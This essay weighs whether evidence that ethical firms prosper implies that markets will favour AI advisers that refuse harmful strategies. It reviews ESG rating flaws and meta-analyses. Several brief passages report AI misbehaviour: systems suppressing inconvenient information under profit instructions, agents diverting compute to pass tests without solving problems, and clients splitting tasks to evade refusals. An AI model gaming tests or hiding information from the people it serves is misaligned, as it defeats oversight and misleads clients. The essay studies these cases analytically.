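# Does ethical conduct pay, and will markets therefore select for aligned AI advisers?

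## The argument from ethical firms to aligned AI advisers

Since the early 1970s researchers have compared the finances of firms that behave ethically with those of firms that don't, and the reviews that pool their results mostly find that the ethical firms do as well or slightly better. Some people infer from this that markets will favor aligned AI without much help from regulators. They reason that if ethics pays, a firm whose AI system refuses to help with harmful strategies should prosper, and the companies that build such systems should win business from companies that build more compliant ones. This may be right for some refusals, but the argument has several steps, and the evidence about firms bears directly on only the first few.

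An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends business decisions to the firm or person it serves (the client), or carries them out as an agent. A refusal means declining to recommend or carry out a strategy because of the harm it would do. Ethical conduct, for a firm, means not gaining by deceiving or harming other people, even when the act is legal. AI advisers already exist, and people increasingly turn to AI for advice as it improves, according to *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), a research note from Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AI systems to advise chief executives and political leaders, and to run whole organizations.

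People asked whether honesty is the best policy long before there were corporations. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks why anyone would stay just if a magic ring made them invisible, and so safe from punishment. In 1751 David Hume described a "sensible knave" who grants that honesty is a good general rule and then profits from the exceptions. Philosophers relied mostly on thought experiments, but in the early 1970s people began to study the question using data on firms. Milton Friedman had recently argued that a business's only social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules, and campaigners had begun to rate companies on their pollution. In 1972 the journalist Milton Moskowitz published a list of socially responsible companies whose shares he thought worth buying. The same year, Joseph Bragdon and John Marlin compared paper companies' pollution records with their profits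 and found that the cleaner companies tended to be more profitable. Stanley Vance looked at share prices in 1975 and found the opposite.

Half a century later, the view that ethical conduct pays has become business advice. In *Prioritizing Profitability Over Ethics Is a Losing Strategy*, an opinion column for *Entrepreneur*, Walker (2025) tells company leaders that studies show ethical companies earn more in the long run, and urges them to vet their AI vendors' ethics as well as their own practices. A more general version of the argument doesn't rely on studies of firms. *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if engineers solve the technical problems of alignment, market forces and regulation will shape AI systems' values more than the developers' own values will. Companies that don't cater to their customers generally lose out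 to companies that do. That seems a reasonable default, but it doesn't establish what customers want.

### Two kinds of alignment

In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that AI labs have a strong natural incentive to align their models because people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). That is a reason to align an agent with its user, but an agent can do everything its user asks and still do great harm to somebody else.

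Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, base their account of alignment on this difference. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It has social alignment when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation system to maximize engagement on a social network, and keeps using it after learning that it is making politics more polarized. The system is directly aligned with Mark but not socially aligned. In another example, a developer named Ted leaves race out of the data for a résumé screener, but the screener infers race from names and addresses and makes biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted wanted no bias.

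Korinek and Balwit's "operator" covers whoever creates, runs and controls the system. An AI adviser's developer and client are usually different parties, so "user alignment" is a clearer name for doing what the client wants. Social alignment means also giving weight to people outside the client relationship whom a decision would harm. A socially aligned system can still cause some people losses. For example, Korinek and Balwit count a system as socially aligned if it helps a firm improve its product and so take sales from rivals, because society permits such competition and benefits from it. Where members of society disagree about what is best, social alignment does not determine what the system should do.

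In one hypothetical case, a lender asks its AI adviser about adding a fee that many customers will misread. In another, a factory asks about dumping its waste cheaply where it will foul the water of people downstream. If the plan is profitable, user alignment in the narrow sense favors going ahead, while social alignment favors refusing. Both harms are what Korinek and Balwit call externalities, meaning effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Their examples include a system that manipulates consumers into buying goods on false pretexts.

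The victims differ, though, in what they can do about it. Once the lender's customers understand the fee, they can leave and warn others. Theirs is counterparty harm, which is harm to people who deal with the firm and can stop doing so, such as customers, suppliers and investors. The people downstream suffer third-party harm. They can sue or press for regulation, but they can't put market pressure on the factory because they buy nothing from it.

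Either case could arise without bad intent or an unusual instruction. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) opens with a financial firm that tells its AI assistant to "prioritize shareholder value" and a manufacturer that frames its assistant's role around "maximizing profitability". Instructions like these led AI systems to suppress inconvenient information, though how much varied greatly between providers. In the lender's case, customers might not learn what the fee costs them, and the lender would suffer too if the missing information included a warning about lawsuits.

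Refusing is also only one way an adviser can depart from its instructions. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* distinguishes refusals from proactive behavior that benefits the user and proactive behavior that benefits society. Suppose the lender asks for a draft of the fee. The adviser could warn that the fee will probably bring many complaints, which helps the user. It could refuse to write the draft. Or, more ambitiously, it could volunteer a clearer price list for the borrowers' sake. Forethought read the constitution in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave as clearly endorsing the first kind of help, strongly endorsing refusals, and giving narrower support to acting unprompted for society's benefit. Warnings like this are part of what any competent consultant sells, but the commercial case for refusals is much less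 obvious.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument from ethical firms to aligned advisers runs as follows.

1. Ethical firms perform at least as well financially as other firms.
2. Their ethics is the cause of that performance.
3. Better performance leads firms to grow, to survive or to attract imitators, so that ethical practices spread. This is market selection.
4. An AI adviser that refuses harmful strategies brings its client the same gain, and the client can see it.
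5. Clients therefore prefer such advisers, and the developers who build them win customers.

The claim that ethical firms do "at least as well" as others is too weak for this argument, because it allows that they do only equally well. In that case they can survive, but market selection won't spread their practices. The conclusion requires that ethical conduct raise profit, and a correlation between the two doesn't establish that, because profitable firms may simply have more money to spend on good conduct. The effect of market selection also depends on how competition is modeled, since it favors ethical conduct in some models and punishes it in others.

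Someone who doubts that ethics raises profit can still argue that markets will tolerate some refusals by AI advisers. MacAskill and Davidson consider the objection that competition will eliminate whatever ethical character developers give their AI systems, and reply that competition constrains developers only loosely. Companies with very different cultures succeed side by side. Only a handful of developers may lead the field, and change may come too fast for markets to remove choices that make a small or moderate difference to profit. What the public expects of AI will also depend on the systems it meets first. This argument is most persuasive for rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, which hardly affect sales. But a lender sets fees all the time, so an adviser that keeps turning down profitable ones may make more than a small difference to profit.

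The fourth premise claims both that the client gains and that the client can tell. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) disputes the second claim. It applies George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot distinguish good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims equally, so sellers of good products don't recover the cost of their quality. If every AI developer uses the same language about responsibility, the responsible developer earns no premium for being responsible. The benefit of a refusal is also hard to see because it consists of something that didn't happen. A lender that drops the misleading fee will notice the missing revenue within a quarter, but it will never learn that it avoided a lawsuit.

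Developers can point to real sales in support of the fifth premise. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, described how Anthropic's emphasis on safety helped it win large corporate customers. An executive at the software company Salesforce said that its clients, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it toward Anthropic because they thought the model was more secure. But these buyers wanted a model that outsiders could not easily trick, that kept company secrets and that followed instructions. Anthropic's head of business in the Americas described the test as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" An adviser that refuses to draft the lender's fee fails that test. The sales are therefore good evidence that businesses pay for user alignment, but weak evidence that they pay for refusals that protect someone else.

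Other pressures discourage refusals, or at least taking time over safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports critics' view that more money will always back speed than caution: Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the leading labs must outpace competitors to profit from it. The labs must also keep customers from moving to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Even without switching models, a client who wants the fee badly enough has ways around a refusal. MacAskill and Davidson's examples include splitting a task into innocent-looking parts and retraining the model.

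Markets may not fully secure even user alignment. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which firms' AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. Price changes restrain this diversion. When agents divert more, firms want less labor, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI work becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws the agents back to it because they also give some weight to profit. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. Such a loss lowers the return on useful work but not the agent's reward for diversion, so the restraint weakens. Each investor also ignores what its own AI capacity adds to the shared risk. Pinter's firms have every reason to stop agents that are cheating them, but the factory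 has no such reason to stop an adviser that recommends dumping.

### Firms on average and one profitable strategy

Even if the first three premises are true, the fourth doesn't follow, because the studies compare firms on average, while a refusal concerns a single strategy.

A firm's ethical record reflects thousands of decisions about matters such as wages, suppliers, warranties and emissions. Many of the ethical choices cost little or pay for themselves. A firm that prospers because it treats its staff well could lose money every time it turns down a profitable but harmful plan, and a comparison of average profits would still show it doing well. Even an adviser with no ethics will recommend against a harmful plan that looks unprofitable, so an ethical adviser's refusals make a difference only when the harmful plan looks profitable. Average profits are least informative about those cases.

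Experiments with AI systems in business roles suggest that whether ethical advice hurts the client depends on the particular decision. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) had AI systems work as consultants and scored their proposals separately for the client's business goal and for ethics. In two scenarios, one about a regional hospital's costs and one about zero-interest "buy now, pay later" credit, the proposals were both effective and ethical, so an ethical adviser would not hurt the client's business. In the other scenarios the two scores diverged, and teams of AI agents were more willing than single agents to put the business goal first.

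*MemeEconomy* (2026) is even more relevant. It simulates a market where AI agents invest in memes, some of which are harmful. Ethical agents earned higher returns overall. Yet agents chose harmful memes more often when the researchers framed the game as a matter of economic survival, and they kept choosing them after moderators had removed one. This finding about the agents' choices doesn't settle whether any particular harmful choice was profitable, but it does suggest that a market can reward ethics on average without leading agents to act ethically in each decision.

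A strategy that looks profitable may or may not remain so after all its later costs are counted. The lender's fee brings in money at once. If borrowers then work out what happened and leave, or a regulator orders refunds, the lender may end up worse off, and an adviser that refused would have saved it from a mistake. If the borrowers never notice, or have nowhere else to borrow, the fee is profitable and the refusal costs the lender money. The factory saves on disposal from the first day, but it keeps the saving only if nobody traces the waste back to it and makes it pay.

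So refusing serves the client only when the later costs are large enough. An accurate warning would then serve the client just as well, and a client who cares only about profit should prefer the warning, since the client can check the reasoning and overrule the adviser if it is bad. In such cases the market rewards foresight, which is part of user alignment. Social alignment requires something different only where the harm is profitable after all costs, and there refusing leaves the client poorer.

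The best reply is that clients choose an adviser once, rather than for each decision. Part of Hume's own answer to the knave was that people who mean to cheat only in moderation tend to go too far and get caught. A manager under pressure to meet this quarter's targets may underrate costs that arrive in three years, so an adviser that refuses every misleading fee could earn the lender more than case-by-case judgment would, even though it sometimes gives up a real profit. Borrowers might also prefer a lender if they knew that its adviser would never design a hidden charge. These benefits depend on how poor the client's judgment is and on whether outsiders can observe the adviser's rule. The benefit of correcting poor judgment should shrink as AI systems get better at forecasting, because a more capable adviser can tell more accurately which harms will come back to its client. An observable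 rule helps the lender, which needs borrowers to trust it, but it helps the factory much less, because the people downstream are not its customers.

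## How ethics and financial performance are measured

To test whether ethical firms do at least as well as others, researchers need to measure both ethics and financial performance. They call the first corporate social performance (CSP), meaning how well a firm treats workers, customers, communities and the environment. The second is corporate financial performance (CFP), which can mean profit, market value or stock return, depending on the study. Both are hard to measure, and the choice of measure can determine whether ethics appears to pay.

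### From reputation surveys to ESG ratings

Many early studies used a company's reputation to measure its corporate social performance (CSP). *Fortune* magazine has ranked America's most admired companies since 1983, based on a survey of executives, directors and analysts. They score companies in their own industry on qualities that include responsibility to the community and the environment, but also financial soundness and long-term investment value. *Under Construction*, which covers several decades of these rankings, found that people scoring a company's reputation rely heavily on its financial performance, although they have begun to consider social performance too. *Corporate social responsibility behaviors and corporate reputation* (2018) found that financial performance contributed most to a place on the magazine's list. So when a study uses such scores to measure ethics, part of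 their correlation with profit comes from the financial performance already reflected in them.

KLD Research & Analytics, a Boston firm that began in 1988 as a service for socially minded investors, offered a better measure. *The Social Origins of ESG?* (Eccles, Lee and Stroehle) reconstructs its history from documents and interviews with its founders. KLD's analysts at first assessed each company on eight dimensions. They rated community relations, employee relations, the environment, products, and the treatment of women and minorities on a scale from "major strength" to "major weakness" (KLD later called weaknesses "concerns"). Military contracts, nuclear power and business in South Africa could only count against a company. The analysts used information from outside the company where possible. KLD deliberately published no total score, so investors had to decide by their own values how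 much a nuclear plant should count against good treatment of staff.

Researchers often combine a company's ethical strengths and concerns into a single score by subtracting the number of concerns from the number of strengths. This can give a company with a generous charity program and a record of toxic spills the same score as a company with neither. Eccles and colleagues compared four studies of ethics and profit that all used KLD data and found that each calculated the total differently, so the results are not strictly comparable.

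Combining strengths with concerns also mixes more reliable information with less reliable information, at least for the environment. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, compared KLD's environmental scores with companies' pollution and their violations of environmental rules. The concerns summarized past performance fairly well, and companies with more of them went on to pollute slightly more and break rules slightly more often. The strengths did not accurately predict either outcome.

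In 2010 the financial data company MSCI acquired both KLD and a rival, Innovest. KLD assessed how a company affected society, while Innovest looked for issues likely to affect the company's own value and graded each company against others in its industry, from AAA to CCC. According to Eccles and colleagues, MSCI kept Innovest's method because clients wanted financially focused assessments and because it was easier to extend to more companies. MSCI still supplies academics with KLD-style data, but derives it from information collected for its other ratings, so scores from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

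The usual measure of ethical conduct today is the ESG rating, a commercial score of a company's environmental, social and governance record. Two of the largest raters describe their ratings as measures of risk to the company, although the name suggests a grade for good conduct. MSCI (2026) writes that the one purpose of its ratings is to measure resilience to financially material risks. Sustainalytics' *Methodology Abstract ESG Risk Ratings* (2024) counts an issue as relevant only if it could substantially affect the company's economic value.

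Both raters have recently moved further in this direction. Under its *ESG Risk Rating Methodology Update* (2025), Sustainalytics judges a scandal or accident only by its potential effect on the value of the firm responsible, and incidents in the two mildest categories no longer affect the score. According to MSCI's *ESG Ratings model update*, its new model puts more emphasis on financially relevant, quantitative data. The model dates from March 2026 (MSCI, *ESG Ratings Model History*, 2026).

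If the people downstream can't make the factory pay for dumping its waste, the dumping poses little financial risk, and a rater who applies these definitions strictly has little reason to mark the factory down. The lender's misleading fee is more likely to count against it, since borrowers can leave and regulators can order refunds. Such ratings measure how well a firm foresees its own costs more than how much it cares about other people. Using them also makes it easier to find that "ethics pays", because firms that manage their financially important risks well should do well financially whatever their ethics.

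### Why raters disagree

Suppose a small paint maker has low staff turnover, but several former employees are suing it over unpaid overtime. It uses water carefully, and it lobbies against limits on solvent fumes. Two raters score it from 0 to 10, where 5 is average. The first judges labor practices by turnover and gives an 8. It gives a 7 for water and weights the two equally, for a total of 7.5. The second judges labor practices by lawsuits and gives a 2. It also gives a 7 for water, but it also scores lobbying, giving it a 2. With 40% of the weight on labor and 30% on each of the others, its total is 3.5. The company looks like a leader to the first rater's clients and a laggard to the second's, although neither rater has any facts wrong.

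Most of the four-point gap comes from the labor score. If the first rater had used lawsuits instead of turnover, its total would have fallen from 7.5 to 4.5. Adding lobbying, with equal weights, would lower it further to about 3.7, and the second rater's heavier weight on labor accounts for the rest of the gap.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six ESG raters gave the same 924 companies in 2014. It sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each rater gave each category. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, the correlation between two raters averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. For credit ratings, the correlation is 0.99. Differences in measurement, such as whether to judge labor practices by staff turnover or by lawsuits, accounted for 56% of the disagreement. Differences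 in scope, such as whether to consider lobbying, accounted for 38%, and differences in weights accounted for 6%.

Differences in how much raters think each issue matters explain very little of their disagreement. Much of the disagreement is about what companies are actually like. Anybody can look up whether a company separates the jobs of chair and chief executive, yet raters' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. For lobbying, two raters' scores were negatively correlated. One rater could put a company in the top tenth while another scored it below average.

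*Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (Chatterji et al., 2016) found low agreement among six raters, even after adjusting for differences in the raters' stated definitions of responsibility.

Raters can disagree because they specialize, not only because they do bad work. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, by Azarmsa and Shapiro, models two raters who can each specialize in one category or cover both. Specialists disagree more because they measure different things, but together they give investors more information. On this view, some of the 38% of disagreement due to scope could be useful. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 56% that arises when raters assess the same category and reach different answers, and Azarmsa and Shapiro accept that disagreement can also come from noisy measurement. Nor does a researcher benefit from specialization when using one specialist's rating as a measure of ethics in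 general. Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about whether ethical firms prosper because they use different raters' data and so classify different firms as ethical.

### Scores that change after the fact

To test whether ethical firms prospered after 2011, researchers need to know which firms looked ethical in 2011, but a ratings database may not preserve that record. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compared two downloads of the scores that Refinitiv, a major rater, gave to companies for the years 2011 to 2017. The first download was from September 2018 and the second from September 2020. In between, Refinitiv had changed its method and applied the new one to past years as well. The median score for the same company and year was 18% lower in the second download, and only 70% of the observations in the top tenth were the same in both downloads.

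In the original data, a company's environmental and social score had no detectable relationship with its later stock return. In the rewritten data, companies that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical step up from the average) had returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. Investors could not have earned that extra return by following the ratings, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time.

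Berg, Fabisik and Sautner suspect a commercial motive for the rewriting. Investors pay for the ratings and prefer ones that predict returns, and companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get better environmental and social scores for that year when the scores were rewritten. This pattern suggests intent but doesn't prove it. Refinitiv said that it had begun to consider which issues matter in each industry and had stopped giving half marks to companies that did not report a figure. Changes like these might favor successful companies without anyone intending it. The scores were also rewritten more than once. Two downloads made six weeks apart in early 2021 differed in 86% of the historical scores, though the underlying data had changed for only 6%.

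Kräussl, Rauh and Stefanova (2025) found the same problem when measuring a different outcome. In *Is ESG a Sideshow?*, they built a set of ratings as they stood at each date and found that better-rated companies don't go on to acquire more assets. A researcher using a standard ratings product, which includes restated scores, might wrongly conclude that they do.

Ratings can also stay the same when they should change. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) describes an attempt to reconstruct MSCI's ratings from 2014 to 2022 using its published rules. The published scores clustered just short of the boundaries between letter grades. The scores reconstructed for the stage before MSCI's internal committees reviewed them did not, which suggests that the committees were keeping ratings from changing. MSCI disputes this, arguing that the researchers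 could not fully replicate its scoring, that at least a quarter of its ratings change every year, and that the current distribution of scores is smooth. The current distribution is weak evidence about 2014 to 2022, especially since MSCI says it addressed any historical patterns by updating its method. The dispute over replication is harder for outsiders to settle.

### Random error and halos

These faults don't all bias the results in the same direction. Random error in the ethics score makes any real link with profit look weaker, because it mixes some ethical firms in with the unethical ones and vice versa.

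The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Let the reliability of a score be the share of its variation that comes from real differences in conduct. If the error is random, and profit is measured perfectly, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability).

When two raters measure the same thing with equally large, independent errors, the correlation between them equals the reliability of each. Real raters don't quite fit that description, but their average correlation of 0.54 can serve as a rough estimate of reliability. Error in the ratings shrinks a measured correlation by the square root of their reliability, here about 0.73, so a true correlation of 0.20 between ethics and profit would show up as about 0.15. Error in the profit figure would shrink it further. This is a reason to think that studies understate the link. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that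 ratings contain a signal despite the noise, especially about stock returns.

A halo has the opposite effect. If raters think well of a firm because it has been profitable, its past profit raises its ethics score. Profitable firms tend to stay profitable, so the score will then be correlated with current profit even if conduct has no effect at all. Suppose the correlation between past profit and the ethics score is 0.3, and the correlation between past and current profit is 0.6. If nothing else connects the ethics score to current profit, their correlation will be 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. That is larger than the 0.15 that a real link produced in the previous example, and a researcher who sees only the final correlation can't tell whether it came from a real link or a halo.

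The *Fortune* rankings are the clearest case of a financial halo, but professional ratings have some kind of halo too. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found that a company that scores well with a rater in one category tends to score well with the same rater in others, and that this "rater effect" explains about 15% of the variation in category scores. This may be because analysts specialize in companies, so an analyst who likes a company rates it generously in every category. The finding doesn't establish that profit creates the good impression. But profit did enter at least one rater's scores directly, since Refinitiv's indicators at the time included growth in net income.

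Averaging several raters reduces random error but doesn't remove a halo that they share. The standard correction for random error, dividing the observed correlation by the square root of reliability, inflates the false correlation that a halo produces. It would raise the 0.18 above, which reflects no real link, to about 0.25. Reviews that pool correlations from many studies and correct them this way can have the same problem. A halo from past profit differs from profit paying for good conduct, where the firm really does behave better and only the direction of cause is in doubt.

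### Profit, market value and stock returns

Researchers measure financial performance in three main ways. Accounting profit, often divided by the firm's assets, shows how much the firm earned in a given year. It leaves out costs that haven't arrived yet, such as a lawsuit over last year's fees. Tobin's q is the market value of the firm divided by what it would cost to replace its assets. It reflects expected future profits, because investors take them into account when they price the firm. A stock return is what shareholders gain from dividends and changes in the share price. It depends heavily on what investors expected beforehand. If everybody already knows a company is excellent, its shares are expensive, and new shareholders may earn only an ordinary return.

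The three measures can produce three different rankings of the same two firms. For example, two firms might each have assets worth $100 million and pay out $10 million in profit every year forever. Investors are happy to own the first and require a return of 8% a year. Many refuse to own the second, perhaps because it sells cigarettes, and the rest require 10% to hold more of it than they would like. Each firm's value is its annual payment divided by the return its investors require.

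| | Accepted firm | Shunned firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit divided by assets | 10% | 10% |
| Market value | $125 million | $100 million |
| Tobin's q | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Yearly return to someone who buys now | 8% | 10% |

The two firms have equal accounting profits, but the accepted firm has a higher Tobin's q and the shunned firm has a higher stock return. That higher return is no advantage to the shunned firm, because it is the firm's cost of capital, or what it pays to raise money. A headline that "sin pays" could still be true of the stock returns in the last row.

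Suppose either firm could spend $20 million on an expansion that would earn $1.8 million a year forever. Those earnings are worth $22.5 million discounted at the accepted firm's 8%, but only $18 million at the shunned firm's 10%, so only the accepted firm should expand. Over time it would grow larger than the shunned firm despite its lower stock return, and market selection depends on growth.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The Price of Sin*, found this pattern in American companies that sell alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Pension funds and other institutions that have to worry about public disapproval held fewer of these shares, which returned roughly 3% a year more than comparable ones between 1965 and 2006. They attributed the extra return to neglect by such investors and a greater risk of lawsuits. But Blitz and Fabozzi (2017), in *Sin Stocks Revisited*, found that it disappears after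 accounting for two traits that tend to go with higher returns in any industry: high profitability and cautious investment. If they are right, sin companies were unusually good businesses, and being shunned by investors affected their returns less than it seemed.

High returns can also come from good conduct that investors underrate. Edmans (2011), in *Does the Stock Market Fully Value Intangibles?*, followed companies on a list of the 100 best to work for in America. From 1984 to 2009 their shares beat a standard benchmark by 3.5% a year, and their earnings tended to exceed analysts' forecasts. A high cost of capital would not produce those earnings surprises. They suggest that firms with satisfied employees were more profitable, and that investors were slow to notice. This is some of the better evidence that ethics can pay. But it concerns employees, who can quit or work less hard if a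 firm treats them badly, so it has little bearing on the people downstream of the factory.

A third explanation is that investors' tastes changed. When investors turn against the shunned firm in the table, its value drops from $125 million to $100 million, so existing shareholders lose a fifth of their money. Only those who buy afterwards earn 10%. The reverse happens to a firm that comes into favor. In *Dissecting Green Returns*, Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2022) argue that shares of environmentally friendly American companies did so well in the 2010s because concern about the climate grew more than investors had expected, which pushed prices up. They estimate that green shares had lower expected returns than others from then on. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner note that growing consumer demand for sustainable products could have a similar effect on returns. In that case, the firms would also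 be selling more.

Many factors affect the relationship between ESG ratings and stock returns in different directions, so the average relationship could easily be close to zero, and it seems to be. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) studied more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries from 2001 to 2020, using ratings from seven providers, and found very little evidence that ESG ratings were related to returns. This is evidence against the claim that ESG funds beat the market. It is much weaker evidence about whether ethics raises profit, because if it does and investors already know it, the share price already reflects the benefit and returns will be ordinary.

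Cheaper capital might still help ethical firms to grow, as in the example of the expansion, but the effect is hard to find. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) found that after a rater downgrades a company, its shares do about 2.4% worse over the following year than they otherwise would. Yet neither upgrades nor downgrades had a significant effect on how much companies invested. Kräussl and colleagues also found no effect on investment. Better-rated companies issued more shares and reduced their net borrowing by a similar amount, so their sources of funding changed but they didn't invest more. A stronger boycott, like that of tobacco companies, might do more, but investors' reactions to ratings don't seem to make ethical firms grow faster.

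### The refusals that ratings miss

Raters record policies, disclosures and scandals, but they hardly ever record that a firm considered a harmful but profitable action and rejected it. Even a perfectly reliable rating of this kind would therefore leave out the conduct that matters most for an AI adviser.

Azarmsa and Shapiro note that ESG raters depend substantially on what companies disclose about themselves, and MSCI uses only public sources. A company can therefore improve its score by writing a policy or publishing a figure. Cornaggia, in *ESG Ratings Management*, found no evidence that the performance companies report to raters predicts real changes in their behavior, and concluded that the improvements looked cosmetic. Known misconduct can also have little effect on a company's rating. Three of the six raters in *Aggregate Confusion* tracked environmental fines, but Berg and colleagues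 estimated that the fines had no weight in any of the three overall ratings.

Suppose three lenders have identical policies and clean records. The first sees that the misleading fee would bring in $2 million a year and decides not to charge it. The second never thinks of it. The third charges it, and nobody finds out. A rater can't tell them apart, so all three get the same score. The data omit the $2 million that the first lender gave up but include the $2 million that the third made, as part of the profits of a well-rated firm. Undetected misconduct can therefore make ethics look more profitable than it is.

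To measure what ethical refusals cost firms, a researcher would need to know which profitable plans the firms rejected and how much those plans would have earned. Firms have little reason to publish either. AI advisers could eventually help identify the rejected plans, since both the client's request and the adviser's refusal can be logged. Researchers would still have to estimate the lost earnings, which the client would have reason to overstate and the adviser's developer would have reason to understate.

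## How strongly ethics and profit are associated, and how far publication bias inflates the figure

Hundreds of research teams have compared firms' ethics scores with their financial results, and their findings conflict. Reviewers use meta-analysis to combine these findings into a single average.

The reviewer converts every result to a common scale, usually the correlation coefficient, r, and then averages the correlations. Larger samples get more weight because chance affects them less. If a study of 100 firms finds a correlation of .30 and a study of 900 firms finds .10, the weighted average is .12, while the simple average is .20. Some reviewers also correct for random error in the measures of ethics and profit, which raises the average.

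That correction accounts for most of the difference between the two best-known estimates. Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate social and financial performance*, pooled 52 studies from 1972 to 1997. Their corrected correlation was .36, according to Kurtz (2008), a summary with the same title. The study won the Moskowitz Prize, and the announcement, Sustainability Reports' *Moskowitz Prize Study Removes Doubt*, presented it as proof that responsibility pays. But Friede, Busch and Bassen (2015), in *ESG and financial performance*, a review of earlier reviews, list the uncorrected average as .18, so the correction doubled it. Doubling might be reasonable if all the errors were random. However, the link was strongest in studies that measured ethics by reputation, and the correction also inflates any part of the correlation that comes from past profit improving a company's reputation.

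In *Does it pay to be good...and does it matter* (2009), Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh pooled many more studies, 251 in all, and found a mean correlation of .13, a median of .09 and a weighted average of .11. The average was even smaller for the 106 studies from the most recent decade. These figures are uncorrected, so they should be compared with the .18 from the older studies.

### From correlations to odds

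A correlation of .13 is easier to picture as the chance that a firm in the more ethical half of all firms is also in the more profitable half. If ethics and profit both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, this chance depends only on the correlation, r.

Scale ethics, x, and profit, y, so that each has a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Profit is then partly ethics and partly everything else:

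y = r·x + √(1 − r²)·e,

where e stands for everything unrelated to ethics. Plot each firm by its x and its e, and the cloud of points looks the same from every direction. The firms above the median on ethics fill one half of the plane. The firms above the median on profit fill another half, tilted from the first by an angle of arccos(r). The two halves overlap in a wedge of π/2 + arcsin(r) radians, out of the π radians in a half. So the chance that a firm above the median on ethics is also above the median on profit is

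1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

If ethics and profit were uncorrelated, 50% of firms in the more ethical half would also be in the more profitable half. At r = .36 the share is about 62%. At r = .13 it is about 54%, compared with 46% of firms in the less ethical half, so using ethics scores to guess which firms were profitable would be only slightly more accurate than flipping a coin.

Small correlations can still involve a lot of money. Suppose the standard deviation of firms' return on assets is 5 percentage points. If r is .13, a firm one standard deviation above average on ethics has an expected return about 0.65 points above average, or an extra $6.5 million a year on assets of $1 billion. Friede and colleagues similarly argue that slight advantages matter in competitive securities markets. The correlation doesn't establish whether a firm could earn that money by becoming more ethical.

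### Counting votes

Friede and colleagues' review is the source of the often-repeated statistic that about 90% of studies find a "nonnegative" relation between ESG and financial performance. They combined 60 earlier reviews, covering about 2,200 different studies, and concluded that the business case for ESG investing is very well founded.

Of the 60 reviews, 35 were vote counts. In a vote count, a study is classed as positive or negative if its result is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. Otherwise it is classed as neutral, or as mixed if its results point in different directions. After Friede and colleagues removed duplicates, 47.9% of the studies were positive, 6.9% were negative and the rest were neutral or mixed.

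Friede and colleagues' finding that 90% of studies report a nonnegative relation between ethics and profit is almost meaningless, because the share would be even higher if the two were unrelated. In that case, about 2.5% of studies would be significantly positive by chance, 2.5% would be significantly negative, and 95% would be neutral, so 97.5% would be nonnegative.

Vote counts also depend on the size of the studies as well as the size of the effect. If the true correlation is .10, a study of 100 firms has about a 17% chance of finding a significantly positive result. A study of 400 firms has a 52% chance, and a study of 1,600 firms has a 98% chance. The share of positive votes could therefore rise from a sixth to nearly all of them just because each study covered more firms.

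The ratio of positive to negative votes, about seven to one, is more informative. Chance would produce equal numbers, so either there is a real association or researchers publish positive results more readily than negative ones. The average correlation in the review's 25 meta-analyses, which use effect sizes rather than vote counts, was .12 before correction for measurement error and .15 after.

Only 15.5% of the studies of investment portfolios were positive, compared with 56.7% of the other studies. In *Does Sustainability Generate Better Financial Performance*, Bruno, Van Holt and colleagues surveyed 1,141 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and similarly found that ESG investing has on average performed about the same as conventional investing, though research on companies themselves is more positive. That is roughly what one would expect if share prices already reflect a small advantage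 in profit.

### Small studies with large effects

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when some results are more likely than others to be published. Medical researchers can measure it directly when they have a record of every trial, including unpublished ones. Rost and Ehrmann (2014), in *Reporting Biases in Empirical Management Research*, cite a review which found that 73% of positive trials were published but only 41% of negative ones. Nobody keeps such a record for studies of business ethics, but Rost and Ehrmann give a reason to expect bias there too. Researchers who study companies' social role tend to expect a positive link between ethics and profit, and economists tend to expect none. No large group expects a negative link, so nobody is especially eager to publish one.

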